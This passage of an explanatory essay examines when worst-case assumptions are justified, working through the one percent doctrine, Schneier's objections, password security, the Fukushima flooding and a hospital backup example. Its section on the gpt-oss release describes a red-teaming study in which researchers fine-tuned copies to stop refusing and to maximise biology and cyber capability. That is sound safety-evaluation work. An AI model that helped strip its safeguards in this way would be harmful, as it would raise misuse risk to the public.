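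The difference also matters when a risky technology might bring what Sunstein calls a "miracle", an extremely large benefit. If a ban would prevent an expected loss of 100 but also remove a 0.01 per cent chance of a benefit worth 3,000,000, it would give up an expected benefit of 300, and the regulator should allow the technology. Anyone who supports a precaution because a tiny chance of an enormous loss raises the expected loss also has to count tiny chances of enormous gains, which maximin ignores.

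One published summary of Sunstein's *Maximin* describes heavy tails as making very bad outcomes more probable than merely bad ones, which is not true of the losses in the table or of a Pareto distribution. The journal's summary describes them as making very bad outcomes more probable than usual, which is closer to the standard meaning. Sunstein also suggests that heavy tails and unknown probabilities may occur together. For example, a regulator might know that larger disasters are rarer but not how quickly their probability falls with size.

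### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, US intelligence officials told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan shortly before the September 11 attacks. According to Time, Cheney called the threat a "low-probability, high-impact event". In PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind reports that Cheney then said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty" when deciding how to respond, and that the question was not about analysis.

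Cheney did not say that the weapon probably existed, and it is reasonable to separate what people believe from what they do. A government can have good reason to act on a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear attack, but it is a mistake to conclude that it should respond as it would if the attack were certain.

Suppose an attack has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would cause a loss of 100,000. The expected loss is 1,000, so a government that minimises expected loss should pay up to 1,000 to prevent the attack. It should question the scientists at a cost of 10 if that would stop the attack, but it should not fight a war costing 20,000, even if nothing else would work. Treating the attack as certain would justify the war, although it costs 20 times the expected loss. A risk-avoidant government that squared the probability of escaping the attack would give the loss a weight of 1 − 0.99², or about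 2 per cent. It would pay up to about 2,000, still far less than the cost of the war.

Unknown probabilities don't justify the doctrine either, because it starts from a stated probability. As Sunstein explains, the philosopher Jon Elster recommended acting as if the worst were bound to happen only when the probabilities are unknown and the options have equally good best outcomes. The best outcomes of a war and a peaceful investigation are not equally good.

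In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, a 2008 London Review of Books review of a book by Sunstein, the philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes how the doctrine changes the use of intelligence. Governments normally try to find out whether a threat is real before deciding how to respond. Under the doctrine, a significant possibility is enough to justify a response, so learning whether the chance is 1 per cent or 50 makes no difference. Waldron thinks few people who believed Iraq might have weapons of mass destruction would have put the chance as low as 1 per cent, and some might have said one in three or one in five. But even those figures would not have settled whether to invade, because the invasion itself did enormous harm.

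Opponents of the doctrine can also go too far by dismissing small risks. Wagner argues in *When dealing with global warming, the size of the risk matters* that treating 1 per cent as zero would be just as wrong as treating it as certainty. He supports spending $2 billion to $3 billion to test a way of deflecting asteroids. He also supports a carbon price to reduce the chance of eventual warming of 6°C, which he estimates could be 10 per cent. The doctrine would treat that chance as a certainty, which would exaggerate an already strong case for action tenfold.

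### Schneier's objections

In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, Schneier (2010) criticizes worst-case thinking more broadly, defining it as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He makes four objections, each of which weakens some grounds more than others.

The objection that worst-case reasoning ignores half of the costs and benefits is strong against the one percent doctrine, and against plain maximin, when precautions are expensive. Evans (2012) gives the example of airport security in *Nightmare Scenario*. Long queues led more people to drive instead of fly, which Evans says caused thousands of extra road deaths. But the objection does not weaken arguments from heavy tails or unequal costs of error if they include the cost of the precaution. For example, a hospital that stocks extra antivenom because shortages are so harmful has already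 counted the cost of unused doses.

One objection to worst-case thinking is that it assumes someone must prove a disaster impossible. Such proof is rarely possible, so requiring it would block almost anything. The objection weakens arguments that rest only on being unable to rule out a danger, including many about how conditions might change. Demanding very strong evidence can still be reasonable when an adversary is searching for weak points, because one may be enough. Schneier would put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a change. That rule can support precaution, since the proposer is often the developer of a new technology.

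**Worst-case arguments can support either side.** During the 2010 eruption in Iceland, people could argue that planes would crash if they flew through volcanic ash, or that patients would die if grounded planes could not deliver organs for transplant. This is a good objection to describing only one side's worst case, but maximin requires comparing both. If a crash would kill 200 people and a missed delivery would kill one, the maximin choice is to ground the plane. Minimizing expected loss can favor flying instead. If the chance of a crash is 1 in 10,000 and the patient has a 1 in 10 chance of dying without the organ, the expected number of deaths is 0.02 if the plane flies and 0.1 if it stays on the ground.

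Schneier objects that worst-case thinking treats ignorance as a reason to act, because it replaces estimates of what is likely with speculation about what is possible. This is a strong objection to appeals to unknown probabilities when the danger is based only on imagination. It is weaker against Gardiner's principle, which requires that the threat be realistic and that people care little about what they give up to guard against it. A regulator also can't use a good estimate if none exists. The objection does not apply to someone who expects a project to run late because most similar projects did, since that person is relying on past results.

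None of the objections shows that studying an unlikely disaster is a waste of time. Evans comes closer, arguing that discussing extremely unlikely disasters in environmental reports may cause more harm through fear than it prevents. But that harm comes from publishing a frightening scenario, and an engineer can use one to test a design without alarming anybody.

### Thinking like an attacker

Schneier's attack on worst-case thinking may seem to conflict with his advice that security experts should think like attackers. In *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, Schneier (2008) recalls learning that the makers of an ant farm would post live ants to a child who sent in an address. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to anyone he named.

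The two pieces of advice are compatible because finding a weakness is a different task from deciding what to do about it. For example, a car dealership returned a car to a student on a security course after asking only for her surname. She worked out how a thief could exploit this, then asked whether the lax security might still make sense for the dealership.

Suppose the dealership returns 10,000 cars a year, and checking each owner's identity costs $1. If thieves would otherwise steal one $30,000 car every two years, the checks are worthwhile because they save $15,000 a year and cost $10,000. If thieves would steal one only every ten years, the checks save $3,000 a year, which is less than they cost. The dealership can't estimate the rate from a record without thefts, because thieves might not have discovered the weakness yet. It has to consider how many people would try to exploit the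 weakness once they knew about it.

Thinking like an attacker can also show why it is unwise to prepare for one frightening scenario. Schneier runs a contest for the most unlikely but still plausible terrorist plots and criticises security measures that seem designed to stop specific plots like these. Attackers can respond by choosing a different plot.

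## How to tell which ground applies

Seven questions are usually enough to find out which ground, if any, supports a worst-case assumption. For example, a hospital's computer manager might tell everyone to assume that the patient records will be lost. This could be good advice for several reasons, and the protection the hospital should buy depends on which one is true.

### Seven questions

The first question is whether anything selects the failure and, if so, whether it responds to defences. A failing disk does neither, but an extortionist does both, and will look for a way in through the laboratory if the hospital protects its main server. An old virus that still circulates targets machines with a particular fault but does not change when the hospital repairs them, so repairing half of those machines halves the number it can infect. This question comes first because the rate of past break-ins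 may be a poor guide to what extortionists will do once the defences change.

The next step is to *count the trials*. If one email attachment in 100,000 is harmful and gets past the filters, and staff open 200,000 attachments a year, the chance of at least one infection is about 86 per cent. If the hospital moves its records to a new system once, with the same 1-in-100,000 chance of failure, it has little reason to worry. The count should also allow for failures that happen together, such as the loss of two copies of the records in one flood.

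An analyst can check whether the tail matters by calculating the expected loss with and without the worst cases. If 99 breakdowns in 100 cost the hospital 1,000 each and the other costs 400,000, the average is 4,990 with the worst one included and 1,000 without it. The rare breakdown accounts for about 80 per cent of the expected loss.

*Are the probabilities missing, or only imprecise?* The hospital can ask for the lowest and highest probabilities that the evidence allows, and check whether it would make the same choice at both. Suppose a backup costs 20 and prevents a loss of 1,000, so it is worth buying if the chance of that loss is above 2 per cent. If the range is 3 to 10 per cent, the hospital should buy it, and if the range is 0.1 to 1 per cent, it should not. The hospital needs a worst-case rule only if the range spans 2 per cent. With a range of 1 to 5 per cent, for example, it would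 use 5 per cent under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule and buy the backup. Plain maximin is worth considering only if nobody can defend any range and Rawls's other conditions hold.

Someone who says that conditions could change should say which ones. If anything at all might change, a hospital has no more reason to trust its backup than its disks. A hospital that is about to switch to a new make of disk has reason to doubt its record of disk failures, but not its record of how often staff lose laptops. It should also ask how soon it would notice a change.

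*Which error does more harm, and can it be undone?* A hospital that buys a backup it doesn't need can cancel it next year, but if it has no backup and loses ten years of scans, it cannot recreate them. That difference may be enough to justify the backup even if the answer to every earlier question was reassuring.

The last question is *whether the assumption is a belief, a decision rule or a working method*. The manager's response to good news will show which. If an engineer shows that hospitals like this one rarely lose their records, the manager should give up any belief that the loss is coming, but may still have good reason to buy a backup or hold a drill.

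### Evidence and replies

The table applies the answers to each ground. The last column is a reply to someone who calls the danger far-fetched.

| Ground | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | How wide to draw the uncertainty set | Does a partial fix help? | "That is far-fetched" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adversary | Someone would gain from the failure, can search for it and can change plans | Nobody is searching, or the weak points are too hard to find | Everything an attacker with a stated budget, skill and access could do | Little, unless it makes searching much harder | "It is rare, but someone is looking for it." |
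| Many ways or chances to fail | A count of trials, or a record of similar cases | Few trials, or failures that mostly happen together | The failure rates that the record allows | Yes, though less if many failures remain likely | "Each failure is unlikely, but there are many chances for one." |
| A heavy tail | The worst few losses supply much of the total | A low limit on losses, or no way to affect the largest ones | Tails as heavy as similar records allow | Yes, if it prevents or shrinks the largest losses | "It is unlikely, but it accounts for most of the expected loss." |
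| Unknown probabilities | The choice changes within the range the evidence allows | Evidence that narrows the range enough to settle the choice | Every probability that the evidence leaves open | Yes, if it works at the unfavourable end of the range | "How unlikely is it, and how do you know?" |
| Changed conditions | A particular feature could change before anyone noticed | A stable process, or early warning of a change | Wide for that feature and narrow for the rest | Yes, if it still works after the change | "It was unlikely under the old conditions." |
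| Unequal costs of error | A miss would do far more harm than a false alarm | An expensive or useless precaution, or a probability below the threshold | No wider than the ordinary estimate | Yes, if the harm it prevents is worth its cost | "It probably won't happen, but the precaution is still worth its cost." |
| Easier analysis or more useful work | The hard case includes the easier ones, or work there does most good | Milder cases have problems of their own, or the hard case is impossible | Wide enough for every case the answer must cover | Yes, for the cases it covers | "I agree, but a solution would work in milder cases too." |

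A critic has to prove different things depending on which ground applies. Shlegeris notes in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that someone who doubts an adversarial threat has to show that no bad outcomes exist, that nothing is selecting them, or that an adversary couldn't find them. Someone who doubts a threat from a random process only has to show that bad outcomes are rare.

### A password database

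Suppose a shop keeps a million customers' passwords in a file. Thieves can sell passwords or try them on other websites, so some will look for a way to get the file, and if the shop blocks one route they will look for another. The shop should expect somebody to get the file eventually, even if nobody has stolen it so far.

The shop still has to say what the thief can do. It might assume that the thief has the file and knows how the shop's software works, but has a limited number of computers and cannot read customers' minds. Assuming a thief with unlimited powers would not help the shop choose between defences, because such a thief would defeat all of them.

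If the file contains only scrambled passwords, as in Yudkowsky's example, the thief has to guess a password, scramble it and see whether the result matches one in the file. There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lower-case letters. A login page that locks after ten wrong guesses makes random guessing almost hopeless, but a thief who has the file doesn't need the login page. At ten billion guesses a second, trying every possible password takes 21 seconds. If the shop uses a slower scrambling method that limits the thief to 10,000 guesses a second, trying them all takes about eight months.

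The thief will also try the most popular passwords first, so the slower method does little to protect a customer whose password is "password". The shop should reject such passwords when customers choose them.

An adversary alone justifies the shop's worst-case assumption, even without a heavy tail or an unknown probability. The argument would fail for a practice database of invented passwords, because nobody would gain by stealing it.

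### The Fukushima plant

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the plant was officially designed for a tsunami as high as the level the sea had reached in 1960 at a port 50 kilometres away. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later made several higher estimates. The buildings of the four reactors that flooded worst stood 10 metres above the local reference level.

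| | Height at the shore | Highest flood on land |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed design | 3.1 | None at the buildings |
| Industry's standard method, 2002 | 5.7 | None at the buildings |
| The same method with newer data, 2009 | 6.1 | None at the buildings |
| TEPCO's trial calculation, 2008 | 8.4 to 10.2 | 15.7 |
| Tsunami of March 2011 | 13.1 | 15.5 |

The trial calculation followed a 2002 opinion from a government research body that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast. There was no record of a large earthquake in the part facing Fukushima. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) explains that there was no agreed model of such an earthquake, so the company used a model of an 1896 earthquake farther north. The calculated flood height was almost exactly right, but partly by luck, because the 2011 earthquake was far larger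 than the one TEPCO had assumed.

No adversary was involved, because a higher wall at one plant does not send the tsunami to another.

The tail mattered because the damage rose abruptly once the water was high enough. A wave that stayed below the pumps did no harm, but one that reached the buildings could disable several reactors at once. The IAEA calls such an abrupt change a "cliff edge". Nearly all the expected loss came from waves higher than any on record at the site.

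Doubt about the model mattered just as much. In 2006 an experimental TEPCO calculation put the yearly chance of a tsunami above 10 metres at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, although the company did not treat this as the real frequency. Designers of nuclear plants usually try to allow for events that happen about once in 10,000 years, but the records used for Fukushima were much too short to identify such events. The IAEA argues that the company should have supplemented these records with evidence from similar trenches, such as those that produced earthquakes of magnitude 9.5 in Chile and 9.2 in Alaska in the 1960s. The company's uncertainty set would then have included an earthquake like the one in 2011.

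The costs of the two errors were also very unequal. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports that in 2022 a court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay ¥13 trillion in damages. If we take that as a rough figure for the loss, and assume that sea defences would have cost ¥50 billion and protected the plant for 30 years, they would have been worth building at any yearly chance of such a flood above about 1 in 8,000. TEPCO's experimental figures were far below that. But anyone who gave a 10 per cent chance to a rival model, in which the flood came once in 500 years, would have put the yearly chance at 1 in 5,000 or more and built the defences.

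TEPCO had reasons to hesitate over building a breakwater. In July 2008 its engineers told managers that it might cost tens of billions of yen, take about four years to build and reflect larger waves towards neighbouring communities. The managers asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, which had written the standard method, to study the question, and kept using that method in the meantime. Even if construction had begun that summer, the breakwater would not have been ready by March 2011.

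None of these objections applied to keeping water out of the buildings. If spending ¥1 billion on watertight doors and similar measures would have prevented half the loss, it would have been worthwhile at any yearly chance of the flood above about 1 in 200,000, which is within the range of TEPCO's own calculation. The IAEA recommends such interim measures while experts check new evidence of a hazard. The operator of another plant, Tokai Daini, raised the wall around its pumps after a 2007 estimate put the tsunami height there at 5.7 metres instead of 4.9, and the 2011 wave reached 5.4 metres.

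In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the damages against TEPCO's executives. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the presiding judge thought the company should have respected the 2002 opinion but did not consider it a sufficient basis for rapid construction work, and called the tsunami "not foreseeable". The ruling concerns legal liability, and a flood can be too doubtful to make executives liable for failing to prevent it but still likely enough to justify watertight doors.

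### An open-weight AI model

When a company releases an *open-weight* AI model, it publishes the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then download and alter it, and the company can't take the copies back. OpenAI released such a model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous a determined attacker could make it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

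Developers had often tested whether the released version of a model refused harmful requests. These tests are weak evidence of an open model's safety, because an attacker can train the model to stop refusing. Wallace and colleagues instead assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They played this attacker by training private copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

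They then compared the altered model with three other open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", its threshold for capabilities that significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests and about as well on a set of outside biology tests. It was slightly more capable in biology than the other open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either area. The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

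Three grounds for worst-case assumptions apply to OpenAI's release of gpt-oss. Attackers can choose how to alter the model, nobody can reverse the release, and a bounding analysis means OpenAI doesn't have to predict who the attackers will be. OpenAI can accept the objection that hardly anyone would spend a million dollars on misusing gpt-oss, because the model stayed below the threshold even when someone spent that much.

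But the study did not establish a true upper limit. One team's best effort shows the least that an attacker with the same resources could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more data or better tools might have raised the scores. Attackers can also keep working on their copies for years, using methods that did not exist in 2025. The comparison with other open models, however, probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had, because the researchers did not give those models the same extra training.

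Wallace and colleagues also warn against looking only at what each release adds. If each new open model is allowed to be 5 per cent more capable than the best one available, capability can double after about 15 releases, even though no single step looks alarming. Developers therefore need a limit on the total danger as well as on the danger each release adds.

The most capable closed models have since passed the level that gpt-oss stayed below. OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology in July 2025, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 has since reached a similar level. A developer that wants to release a new open model needs to repeat the test on that model rather than rely on the 2025 results.

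### When the grounds point to different choices

The hospital may find that two grounds apply and favour different kinds of backup. A live copy, which records every change immediately, loses nothing when a disk fails, but an intruder can erase it along with the original. An offline copy made each night is out of an intruder's reach, but the hospital loses up to a day's records if it has to restore from that copy.

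Suppose losing all the records costs 1,000, losing a day's records costs 10, and the main disk has a 5 per cent chance of failing each year. If *q* is the yearly chance of an intruder who erases everything within reach, the expected loss is 1,000*q* with the live copy and 0.5 + 10*q* with the offline one. The offline copy is better if *q* is above about 1 in 2,000. The hospital doesn't have to decide which ground is more important in general. It can use its records for the disk, assume the worst about what an intruder would erase, and ask only whether intruders are more common than that. (If copies are cheap, it should have both.)

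The problem is harder when both options have a terrible worst case. Suppose a flood threatens a hospital with 100 patients who are too ill to move easily. All of them may die if they stay and the building floods, or if they leave and the road floods.

As with the ban on a biological technique, even rough probabilities are more useful than maximin. Suppose the building has a 3 to 10 per cent chance of flooding, the road has a 0.5 to 1 per cent chance, and the move itself will kill one patient on average. The expected number of deaths is 3 to 10 if the patients stay and about 1.5 to 2 if they leave. The hospital should move them, because the highest estimate for leaving is below the lowest for staying.

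If the ranges overlapped, the hospital could look for a reversible choice, such as moving the patients nearest the river first and stopping if the forecast improves. If nobody could give any range, and the worst outcomes were equally bad, worst-case reasoning would not help the hospital choose. It would have to decide by the outcomes it could compare, such as how the patients would fare if neither the building nor the road flooded.

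### Guaranteeing a limit, then minimising the average

People can sometimes get both a good average and protection against the worst. *Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity* (Randour, 2016) gives the example of a commuter who can drive, cycle or take the train. The drive usually takes 21 or 31 minutes, but one time in ten heavy traffic makes it 71. The train has a one-in-ten chance of being delayed, and the same chance of a further delay after every three minutes of waiting.

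| Plan | Average time (minutes) | Longest time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | 33 | 71 |
| Cycle | 45 | 45 |
| Wait for the train however long it takes | 37.33 | No limit |
| Wait for the train, but go home and cycle after three delays | 37.34 | 58 |

A commuter who cares only about average travel time should drive, and one who follows minimax should cycle. A commuter with an important meeting in an hour needs a different plan, because driving might make them late and cycling wastes time on most days. The best plan is the one with the lowest average time among those that never take more than 60 minutes. Here, that is to try the train and cycle if it is delayed three times. This guarantees arrival within the hour and adds less than a second to the average journey compared with waiting for the train however long it takes.

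Randour treats traffic and trains as if an opponent controlled them when he checks the limit, and uses their ordinary probabilities when he calculates the average. The two treatments are consistent because the commuter doesn't believe the railway is trying to make them late. The opponent is a way of finding the longest possible journey, and the commuter wants a limit because of the consequences of missing the meeting.

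The commuter still has to choose the limit, and it largely determines the answer. Only cycling qualifies with a limit of 45 minutes, but driving is best with a limit of 75. If the commuter can accept being late now and then, they could require a high probability of arriving on time instead of certainty. Waiting for the train gets them to work within 40 minutes 99 per cent of the time, while cycling never does.
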